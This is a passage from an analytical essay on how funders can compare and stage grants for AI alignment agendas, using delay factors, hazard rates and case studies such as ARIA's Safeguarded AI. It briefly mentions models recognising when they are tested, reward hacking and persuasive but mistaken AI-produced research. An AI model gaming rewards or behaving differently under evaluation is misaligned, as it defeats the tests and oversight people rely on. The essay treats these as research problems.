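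That may be too low. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. If he is right, a series of short agendas could achieve much of what the long ones promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others still fear there will not be enough time for this before AGI.

Teams can build different monitors in parallel, and a detector for one kind of misbehaviour is useful without the others. But some outputs aren't usable partial results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of small interpretability findings, asks readers to treat them like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. A finished tool also needs the model's developer to run it, because outsiders usually can't see the internal activity of a company's best models.

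Monitoring and evaluation probably help each other. A test is less informative if the model detects it, and a tool that reads the model's internal activity can reveal when that happens. Scoring the two separately therefore understates the value of both. Nanda lists Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests among the work that influenced Google DeepMind's change of direction.

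### Reverse-engineering and mathematical theory

Nobody has given a public date for a complete account of how a large network works. The closest is Amodei's bet that an "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, and the table uses the midpoint of 7.5 years. That is an optimistic estimate for a complete account, since an MRI might require much less. The most hopeful recent work is Cammarata's, which claims that networks are cleaner than they look, but it still concerns small parts of the problem. Different people can study different parts of a network in parallel, but combining their findings into one explanation is more sequential.

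The best defence of reverse-engineering is that it can be useful even if it falls short of its ultimate aim. *The Checklist* (2024), a personal plan by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, describes that aim as roughly proving that a model has some property. Bowman expects that major successes short of this would still supply some of the most trustworthy evidence in a safety case, which is a report arguing that a system is safe to use. For that evidence to be useful, a developer would have to accept it when deciding whether to release a model.

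For this defence to hold, reverse-engineering would have to deliver 57% of its promised value along the way to match monitoring tools at a hazard rate of 0.2, and 83% at a rate of 0.95. If most of those partial results are monitoring tools, a funder can pay for monitoring directly. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved in that direction.

Theoretical agendas do worse. The current example is Vanessa Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, which seeks mathematical foundations for agents that learn. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists it as closed, which means the funding has ended but doesn't show how the work went. The page gives no date for a finished theory. The ten years in the table is an assumption, and multiplying it by a k of 3 gives thirty years, slightly longer than the 25-year chain in Soares's example. Much of the work is serial because later theorems depend on earlier definitions.

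Theorists do produce partial results, but other theorists are usually the first to use them. One question in Dalrymple's plan is how to reason about events when only some have known probabilities. Dalrymple notes that researchers motivated entirely by AI safety had independently found nearly the same mathematical structure as others outside the field, and cites a paper by Kosoy and Alexander Appel. So theory from one agenda can help another, but developers cannot yet use it to train or test a model.

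*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) expresses doubt that approaches with no sign of working on current models will work on future ones. A funder who agrees should set f for theory well below a third. Theorists can answer that a theorem about all learning agents would still hold when model designs change, while a method built for current models may stop working.

Their better answer is that AI could speed up the work. If AI cut the thirty years to five and the hazard rate stayed at 0.2, theory would score 1.3, more than any other agenda at that rate after the discounts. But if AI also brought the deadline six times closer, the two changes would cancel out and the score would return to 0.06.

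### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple designed the programme around a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI system act only within limits that people have agreed.

AI helps experts write a mathematical model of part of the world, such as a power grid. They add a specification, for instance an upper limit on the probability that the grid's controller injures someone. AI then searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a much simpler program checks the proof. People have to trust the mathematical model, the specification and the checker, but not the AI that found the proof.

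The programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. By then, Dalrymple wanted AI that came with guarantees and outperformed existing operations in at least one narrow domain where its full use would be worth billions of pounds. He estimated that after a successful programme, ten more years of research would make it safe to release the full potential of superhuman AI, for a total of 13.5 years.

Delay would damage this plan more than most. Dalrymple hoped that a wait of under 15 years would persuade rival developers to cooperate and use powerful AI only inside such systems. His ten years become 15 if k is 1.5 and 30 if k is 3. He thought people already expected the approach to take 30 years, and in his model of the rivalry, a wait that long leads to deadlock. So a late result might have no users even if no disaster had happened in the meantime.

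The work was also fairly serial, because software engineers needed a mathematical theory to implement, and the applications needed both the software and AI trained to use it. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists durations of 27 and 30 months for the software platform projects. With a k of 3, the 27-month projects would take almost seven years. ARIA tried to reduce the waiting by paying application teams to collect data and requirements before the tools existed.

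ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency cancelled the machine learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. The cancellation freed £18 million for the tools. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team, because he expected ordinary AI models to gain many of the same abilities soon, making a dedicated team much less valuable. The agency later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

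Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple, who is still an adviser, told the podcast that it is no longer realistic to expect everyone to agree to use AI safely. He now hopes that well-behaved AIs will use formal proofs to establish trust with each other and defend against the rest.

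Under the rule for changed goals, a funder should record the original promise as undelivered and start a new entry. Eight projects now share £22 million to prove that widely used software and hardware is secure, including code on millions of Android devices. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA planned for projects to run in eight-week cycles until November 2027, so each cycle can produce something usable. The call's ultimate test of success is adoption, mainly by operators of critical infrastructure and others who run important software.

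Other results are mostly preparation so far, and none is yet the demonstration that Dalrymple promised. The podcast's notes mention a mathematical thesis of several hundred pages, due in September, and an early version of a proof database called Kolm, with usable tools on track for the end of 2027. One application team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners.

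The change of plan looks sensible under the test. Suppose the cybersecurity work has a promised value of only 1, takes 15 months and delivers 80% of that value along the way. After the discounts, it is worth 0.27, 0.22 and 0.07 at the three hazard rates. The original agenda had ten times the promised value, but is worth only 0.21, 0.08 and 0.02 at the same rates. However, the new work does a different job, since a verified firewall limits what a misaligned AI can break into without making the AI better aligned.

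Supporters of formal guarantees have a good reason to expect faster progress than in the past. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, a rate of about 340 lines per person per year. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which off-the-shelf AI models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Models have become much better at proofs since then.

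So a k from earlier verification projects is probably too high for the proofs themselves. But Ammann admits that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Specifying a firewall means describing network traffic, while specifying a superhuman AI means describing every important way it could harm people. There is much less reason to expect that work to finish early.

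### AI that does alignment research

If AI is going to automate research anyway, developers could use it to solve alignment. *The Checklist* calls the period when this becomes possible "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". Resolution's plan to automate its own research is a current example of this approach. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 1.3 years from now. Its Superalignment plan allowed another year for such a system to solve the core problems. That makes 2.3 years, which the table rounds up to 2.5.

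The first step is serial, because the AI has to be good enough before the rest of the work can start. Many copies can then work in parallel until people have to check their output. Partial results include AI assistants that speed up other safety research, but these also speed up capabilities work, so the table counts only 20% of the value of partial results.

Before delegating important research to an AI, a developer has to align it reasonably well. *The Checklist* doesn't require perfection, because people would still supervise the AI and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a catastrophe. But it names reward hacking (an AI getting a high score without doing what its trainers wanted) and the limits of human attention as central difficulties. Persuasive but mistaken alignment research from an AI would involve both problems.

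Only a company with a leading model and a great deal of computing power can adopt this agenda in full. OpenAI had both in 2023, but according to Kahn's sources, it gave its Superalignment team far less computing power than it had pledged. An outside group like Resolution can buy access to public models, but not to the stronger ones that companies keep for themselves.

Automated research's score of 0.10 at the highest hazard rate may be too low. The formula treats the delay and the deadline as independent, but slow AI progress would probably postpone both. The score should then depend on how long the research takes after the automated researcher exists.

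Suppose proponents promise three months for that stage and it takes nine. If a hazard rate of 0.95 applies only once the automated researcher exists, the work has a 49% chance of finishing in time and is worth 1.6 after the payoff cut. If automated researchers improve AI so fast that the average wait is three months, the chance falls to 5% and the value to 0.17. *The Checklist* says that much more capable systems could follow within "a few months or years" of AI that can do research, a range that includes both cases.

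A funder can do little about the length of that period but can pay for work that shortens the nine months, such as deciding which problems to give the AI, testing how well people catch its mistakes, and preparing experiments in advance. This work is more useful to fund now than a general plan to automate everything later.

### How far the promised values decide the ranking

The values are guesses, so it helps to ask how high each agenda's promised value would have to be for it to do as well as monitoring tools, whose promised value is 2.

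| Kind of agenda | Value used above | Needed at h = 0.1 | Needed at h = 0.2 | Needed at h = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| AI that does alignment research | 10 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 14 |
| Full reverse-engineering | 10 | 9.8 | 25 | 42 |
| Mathematical theory | 10 | 21 | 69 | 111 |
| Formal guarantees | 10 | 26 | 52 | 75 |

At the middle rate, someone who prefers theory to monitoring has to believe that a finished theory would be worth about 35 times as much as monitoring tools that did everything their makers promised. That could be true, and 35 may even be too low if monitoring fails completely against superintelligence and a theory would make superintelligence safe. But the funder should state that belief, because the ranking depends on it.

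Automated research has the most room for error at the lower rates. Its promised value could fall by more than half and it would still beat monitoring at 0.2. This holds only if the two cost the same in total, which is unlikely.

### Better than nothing or better than the next grant

Suppose every team costs the same per year, and the funder pays until the work is finished or the deadline arrives. At a hazard rate of 0.2, automated research then delivers 0.24 per year of funding, monitoring 0.19, evaluations 0.18, reverse-engineering 0.04, formal guarantees 0.02 and theory 0.01. Automated research leads only slightly because the funder pays for it for longer. Monitoring is the better use of money if automated research costs more than about 1.3 times as much per year, which it easily could because it needs a lot of computing power.

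Theory produces a fifteenth as much value per year of funding as monitoring does. That makes it a poor choice while good monitoring teams still need money, but not worthless. Suppose one unit of value lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points. A theory agenda worth 0.06 units would then save about 5,000 lives in expectation. At $1 million a year for an average of five years, it would cost about $1,000 per life saved, which would compare well with most charities.

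An agenda can be worthwhile in two senses. It is better than nothing if its expected benefit exceeds its cost, and all six kinds could pass that test if the stakes are as high as their proponents believe. It is the best use of the money only if no other available grant would do more. A funder with a fixed budget for alignment needs the second test, while one deciding how large that budget should be needs both.

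Some work may do more harm than good. Automated research, for example, could do more to bring the deadline closer than to help alignment. Dalrymple warned that the machine learning part of his programme would, if it succeeded, "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce the risk of accidents, and he wanted it done in secret under strict controls. A funder should subtract such harms before ranking agendas, since they can occur early even if the benefits are late.

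### Why a portfolio may include a long agenda

The table has a column for each hazard rate, but a funder doesn't know which rate is correct. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the deadline is close, with a hazard rate of 0.95, and a 20% chance that it is far away, with a rate of 0.05.

| Kind of agenda | Value if the deadline is close | Value if it is far away | Average | Part of the average that comes from a far deadline |
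|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that does alignment research | 0.10 | 2.39 | 0.55 | 86% |
| Full reverse-engineering | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.28 | 91% |
| Monitoring tools | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 54% |
| Mathematical theory | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 95% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 36% |
| Formal guarantees | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 90% |

A one-in-five chance that the deadline is far off makes theory fifteen times as valuable as it would be if the deadline were certain to be close. Almost all of that value comes from the case where the deadline is far off, so a funder who backs theory for this reason should expect the money to achieve little or nothing four times out of five, even before allowing for the chance that the theory itself fails.

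Averages alone don't justify a mixed portfolio. If one kind of agenda had the highest value per dollar at every level of spending, the funder should put everything there. In practice, value per dollar falls as spending on one kind grows, because the best teams get money first and later teams partly repeat earlier work.

If every team costs the same per year, monitoring in this example delivers 0.165 per year of funding and theory 0.045. Suppose each additional monitoring team adds three-quarters as much as the one before. The fifth then adds 0.052 and the sixth 0.039, which is less than the 0.045 a first theory team would add. A funder choosing only between these two kinds, with money for six teams, should therefore fund five on monitoring and one on theory.

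The value of a grant also depends on what other funders support. If they already fund twenty monitoring teams, another may add less than a theory team would, even for a funder who makes only one grant. A funder who copies the ideal portfolio for the whole field without considering what others fund could easily support the wrong work.

A good objection to funding long agendas now is that the funder could wait. If the deadline is far away, starting a thirty-year theory two years later reduces its value by only about 10%. If the deadline had still not arrived after those two years, the chance that it was far away would have risen from 20% to about 60%, and theory would look much better than it does today.

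Waiting works only if somebody can still do the research in two years. A group of theorists that loses its funding may scatter into other jobs, and rebuilding it could take longer than the two years the funder meant to save. That favours a modest grant now, enough to keep the group together and its work in good order, over full funding or none.

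## Staging grants so that delay shows early

A funder who makes a modest grant to a team with a long plan will later have to decide whether to pay for more. Staging a grant means planning for that decision before the first payment. The funder splits the work into stages and, for each one, writes down a dated milestone, a forecast of whether the team will reach it, and a rule for continuing, changing or stopping.

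Suppose a team asks for $3 million to build a tool for auditing AI models in three years. Existing tools find about 30% of the problems that outsiders plant in a model. The plan could look like this:

| Stage | Cost | Milestone | Forecast | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | $0.3 million | A prototype finds at least 6 of 10 problems planted in a small model | 45% | Continue at 6 or more; at 4 or 5, allow three months to try another method; otherwise stop |
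| Months 7–18 | $0.9 million | The tool finds at least 12 of 20 problems planted in a large model | 60% | Continue at 12 or more; otherwise stop |
| Months 19–36 | $1.8 million | Two AI developers use the tool before releasing a model | 50% | Pay for upkeep if they do; otherwise publish the code and stop |

Each forecast assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, so the chance of reaching all three milestones is about 14%. If the funder stops at the first failure, the average cost is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 1.8, or about $1.2 million instead of $3 million. Stopping early loses a little, because some teams would have recovered from a failed test if the funding had continued.

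### Milestones that can fail

The prototype test is informative because a weak tool would probably fail it. A tool that finds 30% of planted problems would reach 6 out of 10 about 5% of the time, while one that finds 70% would do so 85% of the time. If the funder thinks the prototype is equally likely to be either, the chance of a pass is 45%, as in the table. A pass raises the chance that the tool is good from 50% to 95%, and a fail lowers it to 14%.

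Suppose a milestone is to hire two engineers and publish a survey of existing tools, and that teams with a good idea reach it 95% of the time and teams with a bad idea 90% of the time. Reaching it raises the chance that the idea is good from 50% to only 51%.

The first milestone should also test the step most likely to fail. Suppose a project needs a software platform, which costs $2 million and has a 90% chance of working, and a new method, which costs $1 million and has a 30% chance. The chance that both work is 27% in either order. But if the funder stops when the first part fails, the average cost is $2.9 million with the platform first and $1.6 million with the method first.

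When the doubtful step can't come first because it depends on the others, a small trial may still help. David Pannell, in *The environmental planning fallacy*, recommends that large environmental projects begin with a feasibility phase, in which the team collects information about the most uncertain parts of its proposal and revises its original assessment. Further funding depends on the results.

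In AI research, a team can also reach a milestone thanks to general progress in AI. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme addressed this when it invited bids for the machine learning work, which it later cancelled. Applicants had to propose a measure of success for each technical objective and find out how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on it. They also had to forecast how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. In the auditing example, the funder should run the existing tools again in month 6. If they now find 60% of the planted problems too, the prototype has passed its test without adding anything.

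Someone with no stake in the grant should make each stage's forecast before the stage begins. Open Philanthropy's forecasts explained little of the variation in its grants' outcomes, so these forecasts are mainly useful for scoring the forecaster later and showing when a result is surprising.

### What a missed date reveals

A team whose prototype isn't ready in month 6 is late, but it hasn't failed the test. Suppose a team promises a result in 12 months. Based on similar projects, the funder estimates a 20% chance that the result arrives at 12 months, 30% at 24, 25% at 36 and 15% at 60, and a 10% chance that it never arrives.

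If the result hasn't arrived by month 12, the remaining probabilities add up to 80%, so the chance that it arrives at month 24 is 30/80, or 37.5%. If it hasn't arrived by month 24, the chance for month 36 is 25/50, or 50%. If it hasn't arrived by month 36, the chance for month 60, the next possible date, is 15/25, or 60%, and the chance that it never arrives is 40%.

The last column shows the cost of reaching the next date divided by the chance of a result on that date, assuming the project costs $1 million a year.

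| Nothing has arrived by | Next possible date | Chance of a result then | Chance of never | Cost per expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start | Month 12 | 20% | 10% | $5.0 million |
| Month 12 | Month 24 | 37.5% | 12.5% | $2.7 million |
| Month 24 | Month 36 | 50% | 20% | $2.0 million |
| Month 36 | Month 60 | 60% | 40% | $3.3 million |

After one missed date, another year of funding buys a better chance of a result than the first year did, and after two the chance is better still. So a missed date alone is no reason to stop. A funder who always stops at month 12 pays $1 million for a 20% chance, or $5 million per result. One willing to continue until month 36 pays $2.3 million on average for a 75% chance, or about $3.1 million per result. Continuing until month 60 costs about the same per result.

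A nearer deadline makes every result more expensive but doesn't change this ranking. If the funder stops paying when the deadline arrives, stopping at month 12 is the most expensive policy and stopping at month 36 is the cheapest, at hazard rates of both 0.2 and 0.95.

These figures depend on the funder's original estimates, which is a reason to write those estimates down at the start. Otherwise an enthusiastic funder can decide after each missed date that the result is another year away. In this example the funder should certainly stop at month 60, because no project in the class delivers after that.

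At month 36 the choice is much closer, and a test is more useful than another promise from the team. Suppose projects that will eventually deliver pass the planted-problem test 85% of the time, and those that will never deliver pass it 5% of the time. A pass then raises the chance of an eventual result from 60% to 96%, and a fail lowers it to 19%.

Somebody also has to apply the stopping rule. At ARPA-E, an American agency that funds new energy technology, programme directors are required by law to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal data to study how staff cut, extended or abandoned projects. Staff made changes often, especially to timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects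 that staff had shortened or shrunk were less likely to produce early research results than projects that ended up at a similar size without cuts. This suggests that staff were picking out weak projects, though the cuts themselves may also have interrupted good work.

Some reasons to stop a grant have nothing to do with the team. ARIA staged the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI by first paying up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then cancelled the main award because general AI models were improving so fast. Dalrymple recalled in the interview with ARIA that he hadn't thought of abandoning the selection so late until a colleague suggested it. ARIA would have considered this option earlier under a written rule, such as one requiring a review if general models came close to doing what the team planned to build. MIRI's leaders gave up their 2017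 directions partly because they expected AGI to arrive too soon, and a rule can also specify the forecast that would trigger such a decision.

### What staging costs

A team that spends two weeks preparing for each quarterly review loses eight weeks of research a year, or about 15% of its time. A short written update each quarter, with a full review only at milestones, would take far less time.

A more serious worry is that researchers will choose safe work to secure the next payment. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 funding cycles of the US National Institutes of Health's main research grant, which scientists must compete to renew. They measured risk in four ways, including how far a scientist had moved from earlier work and whether the resulting papers were extreme successes or failures. Renewal rates were 4 to 11 percentage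 points lower for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth. The penalty was larger for inexperienced investigators and in newer areas of research, both of which are common in alignment.

Part of this penalty may be reasonable, as Azoulay and Greenblatt accept. They judged risk by what the first grant produced, so some of the "risky" grants had just gone badly, and a funder should renew those less often. But the risky grants that were renewed later produced papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that reviewers were too strict.

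The evidence that longer grants would help is mixed. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant of random size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years). Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five that included riskier projects and faster work.

On average, grant length had no clear effect on risk-taking, but it did matter for tenured professors. Making a grant about 2.7 times as long increased their interest in riskier projects by roughly 10 percentage points more than it did for professors without tenure. Longer grants also made professors less likely to choose speed. By the survey's estimates, cutting a six-year grant to two years would raise the share choosing speed by about 6 points, from an average of 36%. Changes of the size funders usually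 consider, 15% to 30%, would shift professors' choices by only 1 or 2 points.

Myers told Nature that for someone on a one- or two-year contract, whether a grant lasts five or ten years matters less than performing well in the next year or two. Many alignment researchers are probably in this position, so a longer grant may do little for them unless it comes with a secure job.

The professors also cared much more about money than time. They would give up only about $50,000 of a grant that averaged nearly $800,000 in exchange for an extra year. This is mildly reassuring for a funder who wants to use stages, but only about 3% of the people contacted completed the survey. The grants in it were hypothetical, lasted at least two years, and had guaranteed funding throughout, so the results can't show how researchers would behave if they might lose their funding after six months.

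Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* argues that a series of short grants with milestones can offer the benefits of a long one. The Human Genome Project took more than a decade but produced useful results throughout, and even a theorist can present intermediate results and failed approaches at a review. That seems right as long as reviewers give credit for failed approaches. ARPA-E at least shows that a funder can manage projects actively and still choose risky ones. Goldstein and Kearney studied how the agency selects projects and found that its directors tended to fund proposals that expert reviewers disagreed about or called creative, with no significant loss of short-term performance.

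The rules for each stage can also protect researchers who take risks. In the auditing example, if a team runs a good test and shows within six months that its idea doesn't work, it has saved the funder the remaining $2.7 million. The funder should count this in the team's favour when the team applies again. The funder can also promise three months' pay if the grant is stopped. At the first stage's rate of spending, this would cost $150,000 if the test failed, or about $80,000 on average, and would give researchers less reason to avoid a test they might fail.

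### How applicants respond to a discount

Applicants can adapt to a discount as well as to a milestone. Suppose every funder multiplies promised times by three. If a team expects to need 24 months and says so, funders will estimate 72. If it promises 8 months instead, they will correctly estimate 24. When the team finishes after 24 months, it has taken three times as long as it promised (k = 3), and funders conclude that the discount was correct.

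Another team with the same 24-month project could promise to finish in 4 months. It would look like the fastest applicant but take six times as long as promised (k = 6). If enough teams did this, funders would raise the multiplier they apply to promised timelines, and the next applicants would promise even shorter ones.

The temptation is strong when many applicants compete for funding. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 winners.

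Pannell, who helped develop INFFER, a system for assessing environmental projects, found that planners tended to overstate benefits and landholders' willingness to cooperate, understate costs and ignore some risks. He thinks many of the plans he saw exaggerated the ratio of benefits to costs by a factor of ten or more. Funding programmes tended not to notice. A project with a true ratio of 1, exaggerated tenfold, can then look more than three times as good as an honestly assessed project with a ratio of 3. Pannell believes that some applicants game the system, but that much of the optimism is sincere.

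INFFER requires applicants to answer questions about specific risks and long-term funding, and to check that their later answers fit their earlier ones. Independent experts then comment on the assumptions. Pannell judges that these measures and the feasibility phase reduce the problem "quite a bit" without eliminating it, though he gives no figures. Some environmental managers find the extra steps a nuisance.

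Published track records directly reduce the incentive, because a funder can use each team's own k instead of a common multiplier. If two teams each took 24 months, the one that promised 8 gets a k of 3 next time, and the one that promised 24 gets a k of 1. Honest estimates therefore help a team from its second grant onwards. But newcomers have no record. The funder also has to measure lateness from the first promised date, since Anthropic's re-dated security goal looks on time if judged by its new date.

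Independent forecasts work for newcomers too. The funder removes the promised date from the proposal and asks two or three outsiders how long the work will take. The applicant then gains nothing by promising an earlier date. An optimistic description of the work may still mislead the outsiders, so the funder should also give them the results of similar projects and score their forecasts afterwards.

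Paying teams for results makes delay expensive for them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which campaigns for advanced nuclear power, argues for this instead of cost-sharing, where a government pays part of a company's costs. Cost-sharing gives the company no reason to finish sooner, and some versions pay more to projects that take longer.

Paying only on delivery leaves a team without grant money while it works. In the 12-month example, the team would have an 80% chance of waiting more than a year to be paid and a 10% chance of never being paid. AISI originally planned to pay when projects finished. It said it switched to monthly payments after feedback from applicants, mainly to ease cash flow for smaller organisations. Payment for results also encourages teams to promise only what they are sure to deliver, which is a problem for a funder that wants ambitious research.

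Of these remedies, independent forecasts seem best for a first grant and track records for later ones. Where outsiders can easily check the result, the funder could also pay salaries monthly and hold back perhaps a tenth of the grant until the team delivers.

### How alignment funders follow up now

The Alignment Project already collects most of the information needed to calculate k. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires applicants to describe their deliverables and timeline in up to 500 words. Most projects should last 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default. According to AISI's *How to apply*, teams receive each monthly payment after the work is done, and only if they report on their milestones. At the end they submit a final report, and staff check whether the team achieved everything it agreed to.

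If the first round kept to its timetable, the earliest one-year projects are finishing about now. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not seem to have published any comparison of promised and actual dates. Even a simple one would be valuable, since no delay factor in the existing records comes from alignment research. Sixty projects would give the share that finished on time to within about 13 percentage points, which is rough but much better than using a figure from ten weapon systems. There may not be another chance soon, because AISI has said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

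The Long-Term Future Fund has made far more grants, over 820 since 2017 worth just under $35 million, but it is closing. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's track record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people, so the new team should not inherit its name. That is a fair reason to start afresh, but knowledge of how the old grants turned out may be lost when the people who made them leave.

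Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to publish quarterly reports that include an impact assessment, and expects the first before the end of this year, according to EA Funds. The fund will list most grants in a public database and include confidential ones only in the totals. The announcement doesn't mention promised dates, though adding them would take little work.

Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that in 2026 the organization approached eight funders and other evaluators working on global catastrophic risks. Only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for assessment. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027.

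For others to estimate k and f, funders would need to publish a few facts about each grant:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Start date, and the deliverable and date first promised | Gives the promised duration and reveals changed goals |
| The funder's forecast for each milestone | Shows how far to trust the next forecast |
| Every later change, with its date and reason | Stops a revised deadline from hiding a delay |
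| Date of delivery, or date and reason for stopping | Gives the actual duration and keeps abandoned projects in the class |
| How much of the deliverable arrived, and who used it within a year | Helps to estimate f |

Funders should list every grant from a given year, but they don't have to name the teams. An anonymous table would be enough to build a reference class, although a funder judging a particular team would still have to ask for that team's own record.
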